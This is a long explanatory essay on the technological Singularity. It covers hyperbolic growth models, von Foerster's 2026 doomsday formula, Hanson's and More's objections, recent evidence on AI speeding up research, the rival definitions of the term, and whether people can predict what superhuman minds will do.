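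Economists have often chosen equations that rule out an exponent above 1, because infinite knowledge seems absurd. Sandberg thought this was too strict, since a formula can fit well for centuries and fail only as it approaches infinity. The equation also leaves out growth that eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite on every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the example of growth proportional to X multiplied by its logarithm.

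### Infinity in four years

Yudkowsky put the idea in its most memorable form in the 1990s. Computing speed doubles every two years. Suppose that artificial researchers take over the work of improving computers, and that they run on the computers they improve. After the first two years they think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on:

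2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

This is a hyperbolic curve, so speed doubles infinitely many times within four years and becomes infinite when they end.

In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), Yudkowsky used the series to forecast the Singularity for 2021, based on the computing speeds of the time, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. But the series leaves out most of the work of making computers. It counts only thinking, which is the one part of chip-making that speeds up when the researchers think faster. The twenty-seventh doubling would take less than a second, and in that time the researchers would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture it and start running on it.

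*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits similar arithmetic to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, who published a model in 1985, before Yudkowsky's version. In Sandberg's account of the model, a community of computer scientists spends money on artificial colleagues, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the whole community. The price of computing initially halves every four years. If the first year's budget could buy as many artificial scientists as there are human ones, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one. A budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times longer because most of the wait passes before the feedback speeds up growth.

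The Forethought paper's main contribution is to ask how long one trip round the loop takes, which it calls the generation time. This matters more than how much each trip achieves. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so growth can't become infinite by then, however large the gains. If the trips shorten fast enough that their total time is finite, even a small improvement on each trip produces a singularity.

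If each new generation of machines in Yudkowsky's series took at least a month to get running, the first five doublings would still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, but every later one would take a month. At the four-year mark, when the original series reaches infinite speed, the machines would be 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they would be about 260,000 times as fast. This growth has no singularity in the mathematical sense, but it would still alarm most people living through it.

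### Friday 13 November 2026

The date predicted by one formula of this kind has already passed. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They had collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for a curve to fit them.

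Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. A species that communicates can form coalitions until it is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population may then bring better living conditions and faster growth. They let the growth rate rise with population size, and their fit gave a value of 2.01 for p in the growth equation.

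"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" estimates world population as 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday, with that number raised to the power 0.99. Over nearly two thousand years, the formula differed from population estimates by about 7 per cent on average. The fit put doomsday at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, one of several in the paper, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The paper predicts that food will keep pace with population, so people will not starve but will "be squeezed to death". It calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. It also runs the formula backwards to find Adam, the first human being, and gets a date 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

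The formula, though a joke, matched world population well for a while. The table compares it with United Nations estimates, in billions of people at mid-year for every year except the last.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1985 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

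In 1987 the systems theorist Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), points out that the formula predicted population better than most demographers did in the 1970s and 1980s. The actual population began to fall behind the formula in about 1993. By then the formula required growth of nearly 3 per cent a year, and the actual rate was about half that. On the predicted day, the population was growing by a little over 0.8 per cent a year, or some 70 million people. Researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, where superintelligent computers were among the threats on the agenda, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026).

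The curve became biologically impossible well before the last day. From about the middle of May 2025, the formula has the population doubling in less than nine months, which would have required every female on Earth, of any age, to give birth to twins at once. The formula leaves out generation time, which is long in humans. It still agreed well with two thousand years of data because generation time does not limit growth when a population takes centuries to double.

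The forecast began to fail within a few years of the article, and not because of biological limits. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, also quoted by UA.News, dates the peak growth rate to the early 1960s. Families were choosing to have fewer children, and the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended smaller families, through a "peoplo-stat", a control that would bring the average family down to just over two children.

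The economist Michael Kremer had explained the old pattern with a loop much like the FAQ's, in which more people make more inventions and inventions feed more people. The loop broke when parents stopped having more children as they got richer. Scott Alexander, in an essay also released as an episode of the SSC Podcast (2019), suggested that the Singularity was in effect cancelled around 1960, and that AI might reinstate it because companies can use money to create more artificial researchers even if richer parents no longer have more children. That seems right about what would have to happen, but the next curve would then depend on whether the new loop works, which we cannot learn from two thousand years of population figures.

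Unlike the number of people, the average time between a machine's mistakes can be infinite. If a program that fails once in a hundred tasks improves until it never fails, this average goes to infinity while its success rate rises only from 99 to 100 per cent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the point to a popular measure of AI, the length of the tasks that a system can complete. That length could become infinite for one set of office tasks without the system being cleverer than a person in general.

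### Harder problems

Hanson's main objection in 1998 was that Good's loop leaves out the difficulty of the work. He imagined an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter. If every round is equally hard, each takes about 1 per cent less time than the one before. If the first round takes a year, infinitely many rounds take 101 years, and the engineer's intelligence is then infinite. If each round is instead 1 per cent harder than the last, every round takes exactly a year, and intelligence grows by only 1 per cent a year forever. If each round is 2 per cent harder, growth slows.

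He thought difficulty usually rises, because people pick the easy improvements first. Students get better at learning as they learn, but the benefit of another year of school eventually shrinks. Average IQ scores had risen at a steady pace for most of a century. Computers had made engineers far more productive without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design. Later evidence supports him on chips. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad relies on the same kind of evidence in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", a paper that Harris summarises for a general audience.

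On the Extropians list, Hanson and Hal Finney argued about whether faster processors speed up progress. In a post selected by Finney and colleagues, Hanson wrote that growth had risen enormously over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that processors had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Finney answered that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total brainpower to matter, but that they would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson granted that this was plausible, but said that if growth then followed computing power, the economy would double about every two years. He was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario, though it would be much faster than the American economy, which takes about thirty years to double.

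This argument can't be settled in general terms, because the answer depends on how much more research gets done when the number of researchers doubles, and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research on making AI more efficient, with a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers. Because researchers duplicate some of one another's work, twice as many might produce only 60 per cent more. If each doubling of efficiency also makes the next one 50 per cent more work, it takes 1.5/1.6, or about 94 per cent, as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings would take sixteen years in total. If the next doubling is instead 70 per cent more work, each one takes about 6 per cent longer than the last, and there is no explosion. Forethought's economists use models with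 this structure, but these figures are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones precisely enough to say whether successive doublings would get faster or slower.

When Vinge ranked the possibilities for the list, an exercise he called foolish, he put a very fast takeoff first. He put no Singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complicated software, and ranked slower transitions below both.

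### More's Surge

Max More accepted that superintelligence would probably come but rejected the term "Singularity." In his comments for the 1998 exchange he wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." By a Surge he meant a rapid increase in the rate of progress, well beyond anything people are used to, but without the curve ever becoming vertical.

His first reason was close to Hanson's. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to use it to make themselves much smarter. More saw no reason a machine at the same level should do better without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Extra speed would not supply those ideas, since a community of researchers can already divide a problem among its members.

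The second reason was that a superintelligence has to act in the world, where it needs money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and must wait for experiments to finish. More therefore expected a lone superintelligence to work mostly at the pace of the slower organisations around it, while speeding them up a little. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. He wrote that computer scientists find it easier than economists to believe that a new mind would transform the world overnight.

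More's argument is a good one about the economy as a whole. It is weaker against an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory that makes its own software, where machines produce work for other machines and hardly anyone has to reorganise. The constraints More describes could hold back hospitals and factories for years while the research ran ahead. The gap between what machines could do and what most people had seen them do would widen, with More's Surge happening in the wider economy and Good's explosion in the laboratory.

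Max More later loosened the idea further. In 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), he complained that the Singularity was "a little bit too 'singular'" because it assumed that many technologies would take off together at the same pace. He thought "a series of surges" more likely, some of which might trail off. In 2025 More wrote two more essays on the subject, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. The first expands the old list of obstacles. Factories took a long time to make good use of electricity, regulators in different countries disagree, and staff may resist a new system for reasons unrelated to its capabilities. Salespeople, for instance, have to trust one another before they will enter their best leads in a shared database.

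### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

A reader of More's August essay asked whether technological change was accelerating, since American productivity had grown by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020, a fall from about 2.1 to 1.7 per cent a year. More agreed that there was no trend towards faster growth, and so far no sign that AI had started one. But he added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend rather than a smooth exponential. The productivity figures are a real problem for Kurzweil's version but have little bearing on Good's, which concerns machines that did not exist in 2020.

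Evidence from late 2026 is stronger for research than for the economy. "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or roughly $600,000 over a working year.

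AI does much of the work of AI research, at least at OpenAI, and its share is rising quickly. Even if a researcher could hand over 46 per cent of an entire project and get it back instantly, the other 54 per cent would take as long as before, so the project would finish a little less than twice as fast. In practice, researchers presumably hand over tasks they expect the agents to manage, so the 46 per cent figure probably overstates the share of all their work that AI could do. It also omits any gain from AI's help on tasks that agents fail to finish alone.

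In 2025 Altman wrote that scientists were reporting being two or three times more productive with AI. Hanson asked whether their wages shouldn't then be two or three times higher, in an exchange that the blogger Zvi quotes in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. Wages are a slow and imperfect test of productivity, since contracts take years to adjust and employers may keep much of the gain. But Hanson's question is fair to ask of any claim based on people's impressions of their own output.

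In "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026), Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Heavy construction spending raises GDP while the work goes on, whatever the buildings are for, so even the 0.3 per cent is not evidence of a loop. The growth sense of the Singularity requires AI to make the economy more productive and the extra output to fund better AI, and by Furman's account the first of these has barely begun.

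Some people have tried to estimate the Singularity's date from data. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-serious blog post of 2026, Pedersen fitted curves that reach infinity at a finite date to five measures of AI progress, including test scores and the amount of text a dollar buys. For most of them, the best-fitting date was the latest the search allowed, which means the data showed no singularity. Only one of the five pointed to a definite date. Kelly's warning about exponential charts also applies to these curves, because anyone who searches for a date will find one at the edge of the search.

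Better data of the same kind might not help much. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, the measure would stay finite for ever, even though the early figures look like growth that will become infinite by a certain date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recommends watching the generation time instead, and suggests that governments might require AI companies to report how long each new round of training takes. Even that would show only how close the feedback loop was to its maximum speed. A steady tenfold increase in the pace of research would still put ten years of progress into each year, even if the shape of the growth curve did not change.

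## Do the definitions describe one event or several?

Some people would call a steady tenfold speed-up in research the Singularity, and others looking at the same laboratories would not. Their definitions might describe one thing from different sides. Yudkowsky suggested this on 18 September 1998 in a parody of the King James Bible, which appears among the selected posts by Finney and colleagues from the Extropians list. In the parody, the Singularity appears to one witness after another, and each describes it in the language of his own trade, but the whole truth "was known to none". Vinge, a mathematician, sees a place where models break down. Drexler sees complete control over matter, and Hanson, an economist, sees one more revolution that will be fast but knowable. Yudkowsky himself sees intelligence tearing down the foundations of the world.

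If the definitions described one event, a single description could in principle cover them all, but people who tried to write one kept finding more meanings. A blog post on Science 2.0 distinguishes an "infinite singularity", in which something measurable such as computing speed becomes infinite, from a "horizon singularity", which is a threshold. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, lists 17 meanings.

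### Bostrom's question

A year before the 1998 exchange, Bostrom objected to one common definition of the Singularity. Dan Clemmensen, another member of the list, had defined it as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied on 1 September 1997 that, on this definition, the Singularity would not happen to anyone who found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even while computing power exploded. He thought "the horizon" was a better name for Clemmensen's idea and wanted to keep "singularity" for the explosion. He did not claim, as Lorrey later would, that the horizon stays the same distance ahead as we move forward.

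In his comments for the 1998 exchange, Bostrom separated three things that people meant by the word:

- **Verticality:** a point in time at which technology develops extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

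Vinge seemed to believe that superintelligence would arrive, that progress would become extremely fast, and that people would be unable to predict much about what followed, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three claims were part of the definition. If the first two came true but people could still predict a good deal, would there have been no Singularity, or one that Vinge was wrong about? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, worth settling only so that people would not talk past one another.

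Three claims that can each be true or false allow eight outcomes. Everybody would agree on whether the Singularity had happened if all three were true or all three were false. The other six outcomes are open to argument, and some are quite plausible. For example, a machine might be more intelligent than any person while the experiments and factories it depends on run at their old speed.

Under most definitions, nobody can point to the Singularity yet, so people who use the term have to decide in advance which parts of its description an event could fail to match and still count as the Singularity. Being able to point to something lets people correct their description of it. Europeans long thought whales were fish, and when naturalists showed otherwise, nobody concluded that there were no whales. Chemists, however, knew phlogiston only by description, as a substance that burning wood gives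 off, so when they learned that burning takes in oxygen, they concluded that phlogiston didn't exist.

Vinge answered most of Bostrom's question. He called verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence, so the arrival of superintelligence would still count as the Singularity if progress stayed slow. Nanotechnology without superintelligence would not count. In that case, he expected tools and design problems to become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. Whether the Singularity had to be unpredictable is less clear. Vinge replaced unpredictability with the milder claim that progress would become less understandable, and he did not say whether a superintelligence that people understood perfectly well would count. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* suggests that it would, because he describes the essential change there as "the development of creativity and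 intellect that surpasses present-day humans" and presents the name as an analogy.

### From three meanings to nine

By 1998 Sandberg had also listed three meanings, which Broderick reported in his own comments. The first is the Transcension, in which people use augmentation or uploading to become something completely different and unknowable. The second is the Inflexion Point, the place on an S-shaped curve where progress stops speeding up and starts to slow. The third is the Wall, the date after which the world gets too weird to predict or understand. The Wall somewhat resembles the Transcension, but only because nobody can see past it. What follows might be godlike beings redesigning space and time, or something much more modest.

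This list doesn't include superintelligence, and its items are different kinds of things. The Transcension is about what people become, the Inflexion Point is about the shape of a curve, and the Wall is about what anyone can know. People would also notice them at different times. Nobody can identify the Inflexion Point, when progress is fastest, until progress has clearly slowed down, which might take decades, while the Wall exists only for people who have not yet reached it. A historian and a forecaster could therefore both be right about "the Singularity" while referring to different years.

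By 2010, in his overview of models, Sandberg had found nine meanings.

| Meaning | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth in technology, with economic and social change to match |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology makes it quicker to develop still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
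| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates a mind smarter than human |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, as when posthumans succeed humans |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings bigger rewards and more instability, until a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth passes its fastest moment and starts to slow |
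| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast at a finite date |

Some theorists expect a phase transition in which the human species becomes a single superorganism, much as single cells began to live together as animals and plants. The complexity disaster is very different from Kurzweil's Singularity. Sandberg describes it with a model of cities, in which bigger cities create more wealth per person, so their growth speeds up until they run short of something they need. Growth then reverses unless an innovation removes the shortage, and each innovation has to arrive sooner than the last.

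Sandberg thought that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, with the possible exception of the physicist Frank Tipler, whom Hanson had invited to comment in 1998. In Tipler's theory, a collapsing universe reaches infinite information at its final moment. But for anyone inside, that moment never comes, so there is "literally no 'after'" for a novelist or forecaster to consider.

Several of the nine definitions could describe different parts of one event. Self-improving technology is a cause, accelerating change is a trend it might produce, the emergence of superintelligence could happen in a particular year, and a prediction horizon is how all of this looks beforehand. In an earthquake, similarly, a fault slips, the ground shakes, buildings fall, and forecasters fail to predict it. These parts occur together so often that one word is enough. But geologists have found faults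 that slip over several weeks and release as much energy as a large earthquake without anybody feeling it, and they needed a new term, "slow slip", to describe this.

Even one of the nine meanings can cover very different events. Sandberg adds that a singularity might be local, in one machine or a small group, or global, across the whole economy. It might also happen on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. One person who expects an intelligence explosion may therefore picture it happening in a single laboratory over an afternoon, while another pictures it happening across the world over a century, and the two would prepare differently. Sandberg blames much of the confusion on writers who combine meanings whose events are likely to occur together but need not, and he includes Vinge's 1993 essay among the works that use several meanings.

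### Three schools that agree until they get bold

By 2007 Yudkowsky had stopped treating the Singularity as a single vision shared by its believers. He sorts them into three schools, each with a cautious core claim and a strong claim (Yudkowsky 2007).

The Accelerating Change school, which includes Kurzweil, holds that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence and other technologies will arrive.

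Vinge's Event Horizon school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as good. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level.

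Good and Yudkowsky belong to the Intelligence Explosion school. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors until it produces superintelligence.

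The core claims of these definitions are compatible. Change speeds up, somebody builds a better-than-human mind, that mind helps to build others, and the world becomes very strange. Someone who believes only this much is thinking of one event, and it matters little which part they call the Singularity.

Yudkowsky thought the strong claims tended to contradict one another. His example is using Moore's law to forecast the computers of 2099, long after machines have overtaken people. This requires predicting what minds smarter than any human will do, which the Event Horizon school says is impossible.

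The same forecaster also contradicts the Intelligence Explosion school. If machines overtake people in 2029 and computing power keeps doubling every two years, it will double 35 times by 2099, an increase of about 34 billion times. But two years is how long a doubling takes human engineers. Machines that did the same work a thousand times faster would finish all 35 doublings in under four weeks if thinking speed were the only limit, and the forecast of steady doubling would then be wrong by about 70 years.

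The Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion schools conflict, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. The Intelligence Explosion school predicts that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves until they approach physical limits. If the future is absolutely unpredictable, as the Event Horizon school claims, they might just as well stop much earlier.

Some of this conflict disappears if each school describes a different period. Kurzweil's curve could give the date when machines overtake people, Good's loop could describe what happens next, and Vinge could explain why nobody knows how it ends. Many people seem to hold some mixture of these views. The weakness is that machines nearly as good as human engineers would presumably already be doing part of the engineering, so the loop would start to change the curve before the date the curve was supposed to give.

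Yudkowsky also wanted a school of thought to have premises and conclusions, and he complained that the old Extropian definition, the time when technology develops fastest, has neither. He asked what makes that moment interesting apart from the definition. One answer, not stated in the definition, is that change slows afterward, so people who had fallen behind would have a chance to catch up, and forecasting should eventually become easier. None of the three schools predicts this.

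### A trilemma for the word

The philosopher Melvin Chen doubts that this sorting is worthwhile. In "A Trilemma for the Singularitarian", a 2023 paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, Chen considers people who believe that a technological singularity is likely to happen soon and that someone should act now to make it beneficial, or at least harmless. Chen argues that the concept of a singularity has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense at all, and that each possibility is a problem for both beliefs.

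Taken literally, a singularity is a point where a formula goes to infinity. One of Chen's examples is water going down a drain, which turns faster as it nears the centre. Its speed is roughly a constant divided by its distance from the centre, so the formula gives an infinite speed at the centre. Water cannot move faster than light, so the infinity exists only in the mathematics. Chen concludes that a literal technological singularity would also be an artefact of equations, and that nobody should expect to observe one.

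The false infinity is a problem for hardly anyone in this dispute. Vinge had disowned it, and Sandberg had regretted in 2010 that the word "singularity" led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. A false infinity can also mark the place where something real happens. Near the middle of the drain, friction, which the simple formula leaves out, takes over, and the water often parts around a core of air. Someone who knew only the formula would be wrong about the speed but right to expect a change at that spot. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, similarly read singularities in models of growth as signs of "a fundamental and abrupt change of regime".

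If "the Singularity" is a metaphor for some great transformation, Chen thinks the evidence cannot support the claim that one is coming. Believers usually argue that technological progress has been accelerating and will continue to do so for several more decades, transforming human life. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first. When a quantity is at 1 per cent of its eventual ceiling, the S-curve and the matching exponential differ by only about 1 per cent, and even at 10 per cent of the ceiling they differ by about 11 per cent. Records of technological progress are much too rough to show which curve it is following. Chen adds that growth in nature always levels off and that there is no obvious reason for technology to be an exception.

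This is a good argument against reading a date off a chart, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Chen draws. Data that fit both curves cannot show that the ceiling is near. Something at 1 per cent of its ceiling can still grow a hundredfold, and if the ceiling for machine intelligence is far above the human brain, superintelligence would arrive while the S-curve was still rising. Chen's claim that the believers' hypothesis is "probably downright false" depends on applying the law of growth in nature to technology.

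Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, is also an argument that does not start from trends. Chen finds it hard to imagine an equally influential substitute for the argument from acceleration, but has already described Good's argument. Chen placed it under the literal reading, saying that it leads to infinity, though Good's passage contains no infinity.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers took a position between the two readings. He described a loose sense, in which faster and faster change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He called a moderate sense "perhaps the core sense". It refers to an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not it approaches infinity. In a later reply to commentators, he defined a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent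 systems creates more intelligent ones.

Chen objects that Chalmers must either mean a literal infinity and admit that it will never come, or mean a metaphor and face the trouble with the evidence. But a term can begin as a metaphor and later get its own definition. Astronomers use "black hole" precisely, although a black hole is not a hole. Chalmers's definition describes a process that will either happen or not. It may never happen, for the reasons Hanson and More gave, but then believers would be wrong about machines, and their concept would still be sound.

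The remaining possibility is that the word means nothing, which would make the believers' claims meaningless too. Chen recommends dropping the concept and turning to real problems. Among other complaints, Chen objects to Hanson's 2008 use of "singularity" for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends followed by very rapid change. By that definition, there have clearly been several singularities already, since farming and industry each brought one. Chen compares Hanson to Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice that a word means whatever he chooses. The comparison seems unfair because Hanson said what he meant, while Humpty Dumpty explained his private meaning only after using the word.

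The word "singularity" has too many meanings rather than none, and words with several meanings, such as "bank", can still be used clearly. Chen's advice to drop the word may be sensible all the same, and Bostrom more or less did so. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* says early on that it is not about "the miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric of 'the singularity'", then discusses one of his three components at length. Chen also accepts that machines could reach superhuman intelligence even if all talk of a singularity is nonsense, so people who gave up the word would still have to decide what to do about such machines.

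### Four futures and four answers

The following table, original to this report, applies the four main senses of the word to four imaginary futures. Each cell shows whether the Singularity has happened in that future under that sense.

| What happens | Storytelling sense | Post-Singularity sense | Horizon sense | Growth sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence without nanotechnology | Yes | No | Not for people who keep up | Only if progress speeds up |
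| Nanotechnology and long life without superintelligence | No | Yes | No | Only if they come quickly |
| Fast growth that people can still follow | No | Not unless it ends ageing | No | Yes |
| Slow change that nobody can follow | Yes, if greater minds cause it | Not unless it ends ageing | Impossible, because somebody always keeps up | No |

In the first future, the leading character is too intelligent for a novelist to portray, but people still grow old and die. Vinge would say that the Singularity had come, while someone hoping for an endless life would say that it had not. In the second future, their answers would be reversed. Stiegler's heroine, whose back no longer hurts, has what she was promised, but Vinge would see only a very rich human civilisation.

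Fast growth that people can follow is roughly what More called a Surge. Someone who uses "Singularity" for any explosive growth would apply it here, but More refused to, because he kept the word for a curve that becomes vertical.

The fourth future is Damien Sullivan's soup of thinking abilities, in which an economist notices only modest growth. It shows most clearly that speed and strangeness are separate. It also raises the question of what counts as a greater mind. In his message to the list, Vinge recalled the 1982 meeting where he first used the word. Someone in the audience thought that one version of the Singularity, in which humanity and its machines grow together into a single larger organism, had happened centuries ago. If a trading company or a nation state is a mind greater than human, that person had a point, and a Singularity in the storytelling sense happened before there were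 science-fiction writers.

The horizon column has no plain yes. Lorrey would say that people left behind by any of these changes might think that others had passed beyond their Singularity, but that nobody ever reaches their own. He would also have to deny that the fourth future is possible, because he holds that whoever is causing the change is clever enough to follow it. The horizon sense is therefore a claim about all the other events rather than a fifth event.

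The remaining disagreement shrinks if one of these futures soon turns into another. If superintelligence and nanotechnology lead to each other within a few years, as Bostrom expected, the first two rows describe brief stages on the way to the same world. Later historians would probably use one name for the whole period, as they do for the Industrial Revolution, which lasted several generations. If the gap is eighty years, people will live and die between one Singularity and the next, and Yudkowsky's witnesses would have seen different things after all.

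## Can people know anything about what comes after?

Someone looking back on any of those four futures could say what had happened, but in the storytelling sense of the Singularity, nobody can describe in advance what will follow once minds greater than human shape events. Vinge told *Wired* that things would be "completely unknowable". The usual argument for such a strong claim comes from chess.

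### The Deep Blue argument

Yudkowsky gave this reasoning for the strong claim of Vinge's Event Horizon school. Suppose a club chess player always knew which move IBM's computer Deep Blue would make next. She could play those moves in a tournament and would be strong enough to beat Garry Kasparov, as Deep Blue did. Since she is not that strong, she cannot always predict Deep Blue's moves, and neither can anyone else who plays worse than the machine.

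The reasoning is valid for chess moves, but it has limits. *Vinge's Principle*, on the website Arbital, much of which Yudkowsky wrote, restricts it to subjects too complicated for perfect play. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw with that child.

To play like Deep Blue, Anna also has to predict every move. If an opponent captures Deep Blue's queen and a pawn can recapture, she can guess the next move about as well as Kasparov can. Guessing nine moves in ten correctly would not make her a champion, because one bad move can lose a game at that level, but she would know much of what the machine was going to do.

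A reader of the Arbital page pointed out that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second, without sleep, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its calculations and more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes. The reader concluded that the principle applies only if there is a time limit. That seems right, and anyone living alongside much faster minds would face such a limit.

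### Predicting the result without the moves

Even if Anna cannot predict any of Deep Blue's moves, she can be almost certain that it will beat her. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport.

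A passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport can predict that he will get there without knowing where the journey starts. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city. This is an unusual kind of forecast, since astronomers, for example, predict where a planet will be by working forward from where it is now.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after Vinge, describes how people watching a machine get better at something become less sure of its next move and more sure of the result. An observer who knows no chess might give each of Deep Blue's twenty legal moves a 5 per cent chance. The article imagines a second machine, RandomBlue, that picks among the same moves by rolling a twenty-sided die. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but she should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue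 to lose. She can predict the same moves but different results only because she cannot work out where each move would lead.

An observer who knows enough chess to find some moves unlikely should also assume that a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a bad one picked by the die, but that a strange move by Deep Blue probably relies on something the observer missed. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised the commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, with its 37th move in the second game of their Go match. A spectator who could not see the point of the move still had good reason to lower their estimate of Lee's chances, and Lee lost the game.

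Anna's confidence depends on knowing Deep Blue's goal and knowing that it is stronger than its opponent. If two equally strong programs play each other, she knows that both play to win, but not which one will win. A superintelligence might have equally strong rivals, and it might have a goal that nobody had thought of.

A superintelligence acting in the wider world would not be limited to moves on a board, as a chess program is. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a modern chess program might do in a game but knows that it won't reach out and upset the pieces. Forecasting what a superintelligence will do requires a substitute for the board and the known goal of chess, and Vinge's critics offered several candidates in 1998.

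### What a butterfly knows

Many people on the Extropians list compared the gap between posthumans and people to the gap between people and insects. Hal Finney examined the comparison in a message that opens the selection by Finney and colleagues. He thought insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand us means little. But their instincts amount to a model of the world, which guides a butterfly to flowers and away from predators. He asked whether that model works on people, at the level of detail an insect needs.

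A less intelligent creature can often predict some of what a more intelligent one will do. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people with nets. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived off humans for a very long time without any idea what humans are. Finney concluded that people might be like ants to a superintelligence and still predict some of its behaviour.

Most of his examples are survivors, though. In the 1870s, swarms of Rocky Mountain locusts, trillions of insects by one estimate, stripped farms across the western United States. Nobody has collected a live one since 1902, probably because settlers ploughed, irrigated and grazed the river valleys where the locusts laid their eggs. The locusts' instincts had not prepared them for this. Cockroaches have done better, but their instincts improved because many of them died. In the 1980s pest controllers put out poison baits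 sweetened with glucose, which killed the cockroaches that ate them, and within a few years some populations consisted largely of cockroaches that found glucose bitter.

Learning like that can work for a species, but not for a person who wants to know whether she will be safe. She also wants to know far more than a butterfly does, such as whether she will still own her house. Finney's argument refutes the word "completely", but it gives her little reassurance.

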